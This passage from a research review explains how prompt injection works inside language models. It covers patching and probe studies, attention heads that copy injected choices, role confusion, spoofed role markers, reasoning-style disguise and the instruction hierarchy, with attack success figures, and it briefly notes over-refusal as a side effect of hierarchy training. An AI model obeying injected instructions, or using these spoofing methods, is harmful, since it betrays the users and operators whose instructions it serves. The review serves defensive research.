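Low connectivity can also occur without an attack. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) found that connectivity in layer 2 of Phi-3 averaged 0.90 for active sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. *What are you sinking?* (2025) found that connectivity in Mistral 7B tended to be lower when links were more concentrated on a few tokens (correlation −0.94). A change in an attention sink could therefore look like a break between the instruction and the data.

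The detector in *Spectral Guardrails* may still be useful even if the proof fails. It combines several measurements from each layer and reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 on seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where wording was least useful for telling attacks from clean prompts, it scored 0.965, but TF-IDF, a simple method based on word frequency, scored 0.951. The attacks and clean prompts must therefore still have differed noticeably in vocabulary, and the attention measurements could partly reflect those differences.

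## Which parts of the model turn an injected instruction into behaviour?

Rennervate's detection of failed attacks showed that a model can contain information about an injected instruction without acting on it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured separately where this information is present in a model and where it affects the output. The information is readable at a layer if a probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer's vectors, can detect it, and actionable if changing those vectors changes the output. In the paper's main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the information was readable from the early layers, but changing the vectors had almost no effect on the output before layer 18 of 28.

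### Readable layers and effective layers

The signal is a command's role, which is either instruction, as in "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76", or data, as in "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76". Yu and colleagues combined 60 commands with six ways of phrasing the request, both roles, and versions with and without quotation marks, which gave 1,440 prompts per model. The probe read the vector of the last prompt token.

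A probe can succeed by relying on a trivial cue, such as quotation marks around commands that are data. In their hardest test, Yu and colleagues therefore reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training the probe. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B, while a classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508. In a simpler test on an unfamiliar prompt template, the probe was perfect on Qwen from layer 4.

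One experiment tested which layers affect the model's choice between two tools. It used 100 pairs of short prompts in which the model had to name the right tool, such as "weather" for a question about Reykjavik and "calc" for a sum. The experiment replaced the last token's vector in the calculation prompt with the one from the weather prompt, a method called patching, and tested whether the model then preferred "weather".

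They also split the vector into its component along the role direction and the remainder. The role direction is the average difference between vectors for instructions and vectors for data. If the role direction is (1, 0), the original vector is (3, 4) and the replacement is (1, 9), then patching only the role component gives (1, 4), and patching only the remainder gives (3, 9). The table shows how often each patch changed the choice of tool.

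| Layer | Whole vector | Role component only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The gap between layer 4 and layer 18 is clear, but it is less clear what the role component contains. Both prompts in a pair are genuine requests, so a direction that carried only the difference between instructions and data should have about the same value in both, and swapping it should do nothing. The direction must also differ between a request for the weather and a request for a sum. A likely reason is that the model prepares a different output when it is about to carry out a command than when it is about to summarise one, so the average difference between the two cases also reflects the upcoming action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to this direction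 and does not isolate role.

### The same edits against attacks on agents

Yu and colleagues then worked with AgentDojo, whose tasks take several steps. They paired runs of Qwen 2.5 7B that had the same user task and the same kind of tool result, one hijacked and one that resisted the attack, and swapped the vectors at the last token before the model's next action. When vectors from hijacked runs were swapped in at layer 20, the attack succeeded in 65.4 per cent of the runs that had resisted it. With random changes, or a swap at a different token, it succeeded in 5.6 to 7.5 per cent. The reverse swap lowered the success rate in hijacked runs to 15.2 per cent. However, a whole vector carries everything that differs between two runs, possibly including the planned action.

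A more selective edit changes the vector along a single direction. If the vector lies further along that direction than the average for harmless prompts, the edit subtracts a multiple of the excess. The larger tests used a multiple of 32. If the harmless average is 4, a vector at 5 would end up at −27. Such a strong edit can show that the output is sensitive to a direction, but the edited state may be unlike any that occurs normally.

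On 240 attacks in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workplace, the attack success rate was 34.6 per cent without an edit. Editing along the role direction, the kind of direction that changed nearly every choice of tool, had practically no effect on these attacks. The rate was 33.8 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for a random direction. A direction based on the average difference between hijacked and resisted Slack runs lowered the rate to 21.2 per cent. This direction may work because it encodes the model's next action, regardless of what led to that action.

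Directions also transferred poorly between settings. A direction from AgentDojo's Workspace tasks lowered the Slack rate by only about two points. The role remained readable (AUROC 0.958) after the researchers removed information identifying the source type, so the poor transfer is further evidence that a readable signal need not be a useful place to intervene.

The edit's effect also depends on its position in the prompt. In another 96 runs, attacks succeeded 84.4 per cent of the time without an edit. Editing at layer 20 lowered this to 31.3 per cent at the last token and 28.1 per cent on the injected text, but only to 83.3 per cent at a random token. A change to the injected text at layer 20 can affect the output only through attention in later layers, so some heads above layer 20 must still be transferring information from that text.

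Yu and colleagues also measured attack success in six models, using 480 synthetic prompts and no edits.

| Model | Attack success rate | First layer with a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 32.1% | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.5% | 8 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 37.1% | 4 of 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.0% | 4 of 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 4 of 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, quantised | 42.5% | 8 of 48 |

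Attack success did not rise steadily with size. The drop from 7B to 14B is weak evidence, because 480 prompts leave a margin of error of about 4 points on each figure, and the researchers had quantised the larger model (stored its weights at lower precision). The 20-point gap between Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B is much harder to attribute to chance. The probe was perfect from layer 4 in both models, so how early the role becomes readable does not explain the gap.

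### Patching a resistant state into a compliant run

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a different choice, whether a model keeps to the role its system prompt gives it. The system prompt made the model a customer-service assistant for a fictional company and told it to decline unrelated requests. The 300 test queries included harmless questions, disguised attacks and direct attacks, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions. The main model, Qwen3 4B, complied with 28 per cent of the direct attacks.

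For each layer, Wen and colleagues averaged the last token's vector over runs in which the model had resisted the injected instruction. They then put this average into runs in which the model had complied and counted how often it now resisted. This flip rate was 3.6 per cent at layer 1, 15.5 per cent at layer 16 and 90.5 per cent at layer 24 of 36. Four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also showed little effect in the first 44 per cent of their layers, and their flip rates peaked between 63 and 91 per cent of the way through.

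The best control used prompts that the model sometimes complied with and sometimes resisted when sampled repeatedly, so differences between prompts cannot explain the results. Without a patch, the model resisted 57 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect of different patches at layer 24.

| Vector put in at layer 24 | Share of runs that resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Average of resistant runs | 93% |
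| Resistant run with matching content | 87% |
| Average of compliant runs | 54% |
| Random change of the same size | 15% |

The resistant average made resistance more common. General disruption cannot explain this, because a random change made resistance less common. At layers 28 to 32, however, the compliant average also began to produce resistance. The high flip rates in the last layers are therefore weaker evidence of a specific effect than the flip rate at layer 24.

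As in Yu and colleagues' work, the attack was detectable much earlier, with a probe at layer 1 perfectly separating attacks from ordinary questions. That probe probably relied heavily on vocabulary. When the researchers replaced some letters in the attacks with digits, a layer 1 detector caught only 13 per cent, while one at layer 24 caught all of them. Wen and colleagues' probe detects whether an attack is present, whereas Yu and colleagues' probe distinguishes two uses of the same command.

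### What a late peak means

Replacing the last token's vector would work better at later layers even in a model that gathered information from the injected instruction at a constant rate. The instruction is still in the prompt after the patch, so attention heads in the remaining layers can collect the same information again. A patch at layer 4 of 36 leaves 32 layers in which this can happen, compared with 12 after a patch at layer 24. The location and steepness of the rise in flip rate are therefore more informative than the rise itself. In Qwen3 4B, the flip rate rises steeply between layers 16 and 24, which suggests that most of the information that settles the outcome reaches the last token's vector in those layers.

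Wen and colleagues also tested whether a layer's attention heads or its feed-forward network produced the effect, by replacing the output of only one at a time.

| Layer | Whole vector | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

At layer 24, neither part accounts for more than a quarter of the whole vector's effect. Most of the signal is already in the vector when it enters the layer. Wen and colleagues conclude that layer 24 is a good place to intervene but not where the model first computes the outcome.

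Attention may still be important despite this split, because heads in several earlier layers may each have contributed part of the signal. Replacing the output of one layer at a time would then show only a small effect at each layer. Testing this would require replacing the attention outputs of many layers together or tracing the heads individually.

Only a small part of the vector matters. Qwen3 4B's vectors have 2,560 dimensions, but patching along just eight suitable directions gave a flip rate of 81.0 per cent. In a related test, eight well-chosen directions gave a flip rate of 85.7 per cent, while eight random ones, scaled to make an equally large change, gave 38.1 per cent. Because random directions also caused many flips, some of the effect must come from the size of the change.

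The location of the effect is better established than its size, which also depended on the attacks. On varied attacks from two public collections, one from deepset, the effect still peaked at layer 24, but only 12.2 per cent of the 90 compliant runs flipped (1.1 per cent with random noise). On two collections with more uniform wording, between 66 and 70 per cent flipped.

The results for instructions inside retrieved documents conflict. In 150 compliant runs, patching in the average of resistant runs at the last layer flipped 43.3 per cent, exactly as many as random noise did. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the average, which mixed 300 different topics. In a pilot with 44 compliant runs, they instead patched in the resistant average from direct attacks, which flipped 95.5 per cent at layer 24. But this average comes from runs in which the model refused a request, and the patched outputs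 were also refusals. The test does not measure whether the model would skip the injected instruction and still write the summary, as a summarising application needs.

### Heads that copy the option they attend to

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced individual attention heads in tasks where the answer is a single letter. In one task, four models answered factual questions with four options after reading a passage that argued for one of the wrong options. The models switched to that option on 30 to 55 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly without the passage.

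In the other task, an indirect prompt injection, each model had to pick the best of four web pages for a search query, and one page ended with an instruction to rank it above the others. The system prompt said that the pages were untrusted and that the model should never follow requests inside them. The added text still changed the choice in 31 per cent of cases for the least affected model and 59 per cent for the most affected.

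For the patching tests, Sun and colleagues kept only cases in which the manipulation changed the model's answer and the model clearly preferred one option both before and after. They replaced each head's output with its output from the run without the manipulation. In Llama 3 8B, restoring a single head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, while the next most effective head raised it by 12. Sun and colleagues call the strongest heads "decision heads".

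To separate the effect of attention from that of content, they then restored only the attention weights of each decision head and left its values as they were in the manipulated run. The table shows how many percentage points of probability the original answer regained under each of the two interventions. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures come from separate runs.

| Decision head | Passage: whole output | Passage: attention only | Web page: whole output | Web page: attention only |
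|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 29 | 65.9 | 56.9 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, layer 18 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 29 | 28.0 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 31 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

Restoring attention recovered most of the effect for persuasive passages and nearly all of it for injected web pages in most of the heads. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations behind the distraction effect, because the researchers changed the attention weights and the answer changed with them. (The effect can be split between weights and values in more than one way, and this result uses the manipulated values.) Attention matters so much here because these heads mostly copy. Their output for each option stays nearly the same whatever the question, so moving their attention from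 option A to option C replaces "A" with "C".

The attention shifts because the options' keys change. Sun and colleagues found one direction in the vectors of the option tokens that largely determines which option a decision head attends to. They removed this direction from all the tokens and added it back to one option. Llama 3 8B then chose that option 56 per cent of the time on the factual questions and 67 per cent on the web pages, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. A random direction had no effect.

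Heads in earlier layers appear to write this feature. They attend from the option tokens to key words in the persuasive passage, such as the name of the wrong answer. When the researchers patched the earlier layers, freezing the decision heads' attention weights suppressed the change in the answer. Copying only the changed attention weights into a fresh run reproduced much of the effect. So the earlier layers influence the answer largely by changing where the decision heads attend.

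This route depends on the order of the prompt. In both tasks, the list of options comes after the manipulative text, so the option tokens can attend to that text. If the options came first, causal masking would prevent the later text from changing their keys, and any influence would have to take another route, such as the last token's query. Sun and colleagues did not test that order.

They also trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys. With it, the four models chose the injected web page 29 to 47 percentage points less often, but when no page contained an injection, they made the same choice as before only 68 to 82 per cent of the time. A model may also use the pathway that an attack exploits for legitimate tasks, which makes it hard to remove the pathway without harming those tasks.

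### Cue-following before post-training

Sun and colleagues studied finished models, so their results do not show when in training the decision heads formed. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed similar heads through training. They used multiple-choice questions with a cue, text that points to a wrong option without giving evidence for it. The four main kinds of cue were a user's guess ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example with the wrong answer.

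In three models, patching eight heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the answers that a cue had changed (151 to 156 changed answers per model). Patching eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent. The same heads affected the response to several kinds of cue. When the researchers selected heads using three kinds of cue, patching those heads still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the changes caused by the fourth kind, in the two models they tested. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

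Several tests suggest that these heads exist before post-training. Base models often follow cues in plain text. They do so less in a chat format, mainly because they rarely answer correctly there, so a cue has few correct answers to change. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised cue-following in the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 22 to 69 per cent. Patching six heads undid about half of the answer changes caused by the dialogue turns, while patching random sets of heads undid at most 7 per cent.

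Gupta and colleagues also copied the heads' query and output weights from a pre-trained model into its post-trained version. If post-training had produced cue-following by changing those weights, the copy should have removed it. In Tulu 3 8B, the cue-following rate was 80 per cent before the copy and 81 to 82 per cent after it. The heads still receive input from layers that post-training changed, so the test rules out only the copied weights as the source of the difference.

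Training the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, was enough to bring out cue-following in a chat format. On a fixed set of questions, the model then followed the cue 86 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples about programming had a similar effect. Developers can therefore produce cue-following in a chat model by teaching it to answer as an assistant, without rewarding agreement.

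Reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons by Gupta and colleagues. They measured how much cues raised the probability of the wrong option before and after this stage, in models already trained with direct preference optimisation (which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers). The increases could be small, such as about 5 percentage points for Tulu 3 8B on one set of questions.

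To test whether attention explains this increase, they ran each version on the same prompts with the other version's attention weights swapped in at six middle layers. For example, if a cue's effect is 0.30 in one version and 0.40 in the other, a swap that raises the lower figure to 0.37 covers 70 per cent of the difference. For user guesses, the swap covered 61 to 73 per cent of the difference in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 57 and 54 questions respectively.

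The control for the swap failed at first because, in Tulu, some random sets of layers did as well as the chosen six, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Those random sets included layer 17, which contains one of the most important heads. In a second round, the researchers excluded layers containing such heads, and all 20 random sets in each model covered less than 30 per cent. This is reasonable evidence, though they made the exclusion only after the first control failed.

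Wen and colleagues found something similar when they compared Qwen3 4B before and after post-training. Their probe detected attacks perfectly at layer 1 in both versions. Post-training lowered compliance from 65 to 28 per cent and made the difference between compliant and resistant vectors at layer 32 about 74 per cent larger. It seems to have taught the model to act on information it already encoded.

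Post-training reduced compliance in that study, while in the other its last stage made models follow cues more. These results do not conflict, because the behaviours and training methods differ. When Gupta and colleagues compared six models in plain text before and after post-training, cue-following fell significantly in four of them. The size of the effect also depended on the post-training method. On the same questions, cues had an effect 15 to 16 percentage points weaker in Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B than in Tulu 3 8B, which started from the same pre-trained model. A plausible reason the heads form is that a stated answer in ordinary text usually helps to predict the words that follow, but none of these experiments tests this.

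### Depth, heads and attention compared

The four studies agree fairly well on depth, as the table shows.

| Study | Behaviour | Where interventions work | Individual heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Choosing a tool | From layer 18 of 28 (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 16 of 32 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Leaving an assigned role | Peak at layer 24 of 36 (Qwen3 4B) | Not tested |
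| Sun and colleagues | Choosing an option | Layer 17 of 32 (Llama 3 8B) and 24 of 36 (Qwen3 4B) | One or two per model have the largest effect |
| Gupta and colleagues | Following a cue | Middle and late layers | Eight reverse 69–92% of changes in three models |

Interventions start to work about halfway through the Llama models and about two-thirds of the way through the Qwen models. In Qwen3 4B, Wen and colleagues' peak and Sun and colleagues' decision heads are in the same or neighbouring layers, depending on how each paper numbers them. Gupta and colleagues report that their strongest heads in Llama and OLMo are the same heads Sun and colleagues found. If so, the heads whose attention moves to an injected web page probably also existed before post-training.

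The number of heads involved is less certain, because the head with the largest effect may not account for all of it. In Qwen3 4B, restoring either decision head alone returned 28 to 36 percentage points of probability on the factual questions, while restoring both returned 80. The eight directions that Wen and colleagues found don't tell us the number of heads either, since many heads can write to the same direction.

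Whether attention or later processing determines the outcome seems to depend on the task. When the prompt lists the possible answers, a head can select one by attending to it, and in both studies of heads much of the selection happened through attention. A model that declines a request or writes a different summary is not copying a listed option. When Gupta and colleagues patched the heads on open-ended answers, the patch undid only 15.6 per cent of the changes in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, barely more than patching random heads did. Wen and colleagues' test of single layers does not settle the question for refusals.

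### Longer tasks and other kinds of model

The clearest results come from short prompts (55 tokens in one of Yu and colleagues' examples) and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They also rely mostly on changing the last prompt token before the model writes its first word. When a model writes many tokens, each new token can attend to the injected instruction again, so a single patch may not be enough.

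In Yu and colleagues' 96 AgentDojo runs, editing the last token at layer 20 left an attack success rate of 31.3 per cent, but the same edit at layer 24 left it at 54.2 per cent. In runs that had reached at least their third step, the rate was 38.6 per cent with the layer 20 edit and 84.1 per cent with the layer 24 edit. Editing the whole tool result at layer 24 lowered the overall rate to 32.3 per cent. Editing a single token may work less well at a late layer because the rest of the tool result is still available to later tokens.

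Wen and colleagues found no effect in agents. When they patched 36 successful attacks from InjecAgent and 10 from AgentDojo in Mistral 7B, the resistant average did no better than random noise at any layer. When Qwen3 4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the flip rate peaked at only 21 per cent. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rate reached 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for noise.

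The two AgentDojo results seem to contradict each other, since Yu and colleagues changed the outcome of most runs by swapping vectors at one position. The choice of replacement vectors may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues took each one from a run with the same user task, while Wen and colleagues used an average over different tasks, a method that had already failed for their documents on 300 topics. The models also differ, and 10 successful attacks is a very small sample. Repeating the matched swap in Mistral 7B and the averaged one in Qwen 2.5 7B would distinguish between these explanations.

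## Does the model keep track of where each part of a prompt came from?

A model has to track which text came from which source to give a web page's instructions less authority than the user's. Role tags supply this information, and two attention heads would be enough to read it correctly. However, trained models also infer a text's source from its style, position and formatting. An attacker can imitate some of these cues, which helps explain why injected instructions still succeed.

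### How developers teach the ranking

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced a method for training a model to rank instructions by source. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output and then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

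Wallace and colleagues made separate training examples for instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. For the first kind, they had a language model write requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained their model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web search result as conflicting, so their training made no allowance for helpful ones, such as the grammar tool's advice in the AlignSentinel example.

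This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the system prompt by 63 per cent. It also improved the model's robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, by over 30 per cent, although the new training data contained no jailbreaks. The main drawback was that the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

Ignoring injected text can also be the wrong response. If a user asks for a translation of a document, any injected sentence should be translated with the rest. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes tests that distinguish whether a model ignores such a sentence, processes it as data or obeys it. Wallace and colleagues included such cases in their training data. When the task was to list the main verbs in a text, the correct answer included the verbs in the injected instruction.

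Later researchers have made the ranking more detailed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and accounts for the severity of violations during training. Developers also add detectors. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes probes that flag injected instructions using the model's internal state.

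### Separating the tag from the style

A model that follows an injected instruction may misidentify the instruction's source, or it may represent the source correctly and follow the instruction anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tries to distinguish these explanations with role probes, which predict a token's role from the model's internal vector for that token.

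To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text for each model and made five versions of each passage, wrapped in system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool tags. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could succeed only by learning how the tags changed the words' vectors. In ordinary conversations, the style of a text nearly always matches its role tag, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and ignore the tag. The researchers also excluded the vectors of the tags themselves and used random filler to control for position.

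They then applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes in gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to the role matching each text's style.

| Style of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

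(An appendix gives 82 per cent instead of 83 for reasoning without tags.) The probe classified text in the style of the model's reasoning as reasoning, whatever tags surrounded it. When that text was inside user tags, the probe gave it only a 2 per cent probability of being user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags feed into the same internal feature and that style has the stronger effect.

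The next test is closer to an indirect prompt injection. The researchers put 200 conversations with real user messages inside tool tags. If the tags determined the perceived role, the user probability would fall to about zero and the tool probability would rise to about 100 per cent.

| Model | User probability, user tags | User probability, tool tags | Tool probability, user tags | Tool probability, tool tags |
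|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The tags raised the tool probability by 6 to 15 percentage points, but all four models still represented the text mainly as a user's words.

For system text, position mattered more than the tag. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, the untagged text at the start had a system probability close to 100 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the real system prompt. The probability declined over many tokens, so the attention sink at the first token probably doesn't fully explain this. A simpler explanation is that this model's system prompt normally comes first,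 which makes position a good guide to the role during training.

### From perceived role to attack success

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the perceived role predicts what an agent does. They placed the same command in web pages using 212 different framings, some of which claimed that it came from a particular source. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise the page. Across 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded in 2 per cent of those where the command's tokens had the lowest user probabilities and 70 per cent of those where they had the highest.

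The relationship held after controlling for the source each framing claimed. In the regression, a user probability 10 points higher multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 20 per cent success rate to 31 per cent. Still, a framing could make the command sound more like it came from a user and separately make the agent more likely to obey. The trials also involved only one model and one command.

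The paper's rewording experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the style and kept the argument the same. It used the paper's own attack, which disguises untrusted text as the model's reasoning. When another model rewrote this text in ordinary prose, the average success rate across six models fell from 61 to 10 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, the text's reasoning probability fell from 79 to 29 per cent. A partial rewording lowered the probability to 42 per cent and the success rate to 26 per cent. Loss of persuasiveness probably doesn't explain these drops, since absurd arguments had worked about as well as plausible ones (60 and 63 per cent).

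However, rewording changes the text rather than directly changing the role feature inside the model, so it could also affect other features, such as how familiar the text seems. A more direct test would keep the words fixed, change only the vector's component along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behaviour changed.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at a security company, tested an adapted role probe on two other models. They used it to measure how much untrusted text looked like system text inside each model. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless prompts and scored successful and failed attacks separately. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

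| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it separated failed attacks from harmless prompts, as role confusion predicts. Attention Tracker showed the same pattern, with a larger difference. PIShield, a probe trained to detect injections, separated failed attacks better, perhaps because obvious attacks are easier both to detect and to resist.

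The way Gupta and Tembey chose the attacks weakens the Gemma result. They added the same kind of directive to some failed attacks and replaced the originals with the versions that succeeded. These versions made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks, so a detector could have done well by responding to the added text. For Qwen, they made up only 53 of 800, too few to explain its larger difference.

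### What a role probe can miss

Yu and colleagues found that a role a probe can detect does not necessarily affect the output. A probe can also miss information that the model represents. Suppose one internal feature is 1 inside user tags and 0 inside tool tags, but user-style wording adds 3 to it. A second feature has the same tag values but is unaffected by style. Both features are equally informative on neutral web text, so a probe trained on that text might add them and predict "user" when the total is above 1. User-style text inside tool tags would then total 3, and the probe would wrongly predict "user" even though the second feature still distinguishes the tags.

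For user-style text inside tool tags, the total is 3 + 0 = 3, so the probe predicts "user". The second feature still records the tag correctly, and later layers could use it. The results of Ye and colleagues therefore show that style strongly affects the direction their probe found, but the models may still contain a reliable record of the tag. The success of the attacks suggests that any such record has too little influence on the output.

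Yu and colleagues could read the role signal despite misleading formatting. This does not directly contradict these results, because the wording of the request determined the role in their test, whereas Ye and colleagues varied the tags.

A model can also keep track of where instructions came from and still follow the wrong one. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions, then compared the results with a control in which both instructions came through the same channel. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction in only 10 per cent of conflicts, less often than expected from the control. Yet its vectors contained a readable signal about how it would resolve the conflict. Training such a model to tell sources apart better might not help, because it would need to learn to give the system instruction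 more authority.

The effect of position also varies between models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied an instruction's position, role and label separately in 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. When a policy sent first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, but gpt-oss followed the policy in most cases where it acted.

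Even a change of language can serve as a cue. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was 3 percentage points, and models that followed the hierarchy less reliably tended to benefit more.

### A correct circuit and an easily fooled one

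To identify a text's role correctly, the model only has to find the most recent genuine role tag and read the role it names. Role tags contain special tokens that only the software can insert. If someone types the same characters into a web page, the software converts them into ordinary tokens.

Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each, can do this. The first head attends from each token to the one before it, so the vector of a role word such as "user" records whether a marker came just before. The second head looks for the latest role word that follows a marker, much as an induction head looks for a token with the right predecessor. Apart from a small preference for later positions, a role word's softmax score in the second head is

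β(1 + s + ηs′)

Here s is 1 if the word follows a genuine marker, s′ is 1 if it follows an imitation, and each is otherwise 0. The number β is large, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitations count. If β is 20, a role word after a genuine marker scores 40. A role word after an imitation scores 20 when η is 0, so the head does not select it. When η is 1, it scores 40, and the head selects it if it comes later in the prompt than the genuinely marked one.

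In training data without imitations, s′ is always 0, so the model gives exactly the same output whatever the value of η. Nothing in that data therefore favours the safe circuit over the one that is easy to fool. The proof shows that both circuits are possible, but it doesn't show that training produces either.

Edelman and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer in three stages. The first used conversations that mostly had no role markers, and the second used correctly tagged ones. The model learned to identify roles by content and attended almost entirely to nearby content tokens. In the third stage, they added tool messages whose content imitated a user's and trained the model not to treat them as user messages. The model then attended to the latest role word at the start of a message, and imitated content no longer fooled it. But it did not distinguish genuine role markers from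 imitations, and attacks that imitated a message's structure, which it had previously resisted, now succeeded.

The same weakness appeared in Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitated markers. Each resisted new examples of the kind it had trained on. Training on imitated markers gave no protection against misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content became more accurate on a few kinds of imitated marker, reaching 36 per cent, but did not improve on imitations of Qwen's own format.

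Current commercial models differ in how much they rely on each of these cues. When Edelman and colleagues asked models which role a piece of text came from, imitated structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Content fooled GPT-5.4 more often. Style therefore does not dominate in every model, although it seemed to in the four that Ye and colleagues probed.

Text that imitated both content and structure was very effective against agents. GPT-5.4 did AgentDojo tasks 48 per cent of the time when injected text requested them and 50 per cent of the time when the user did. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 30 and 29 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two more clearly, at 22 and 35 per cent. These tests let the attacker insert any characters into a tool result. With AgentDojo's default formatting, which changes some characters, the attack failed against Claude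 Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 still did injected tasks 87 per cent as often as when the user requested them.

### Training a model to reject an injected option

Training can make a model more resistant without teaching it anything about sources. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a fifth option to multiple-choice questions that contained only a directive to choose it, often with a promised reward or a threat. They tested 12 models on 3,000 questions with 16 kinds of directive. On average, threats did the most damage, turning 20 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones.

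The researchers then tried several defences on Qwen3-8B. Two involved further training on responses to injected options. Direct preference optimisation taught the model to prefer responses that ignored or rejected the directive. In the other method, a form of reinforcement learning called PPO, another model scored each response from 0 for following the directive to 3 for explicitly rejecting it. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong when the option was present. (This differs from the usual attack success rate, because it includes cases where the model chose some other wrong answer.)

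| Version of Qwen3-8B | OI-Bench | Judging responses | Choosing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.3% | 17.8% | 13.0% |
| With a warning in the prompt | 31.3% | 18.8% | 25.8% |
| Safety-trained version | 34.1% | 30.8% | 37.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 15.4% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| PPO | 14.3% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

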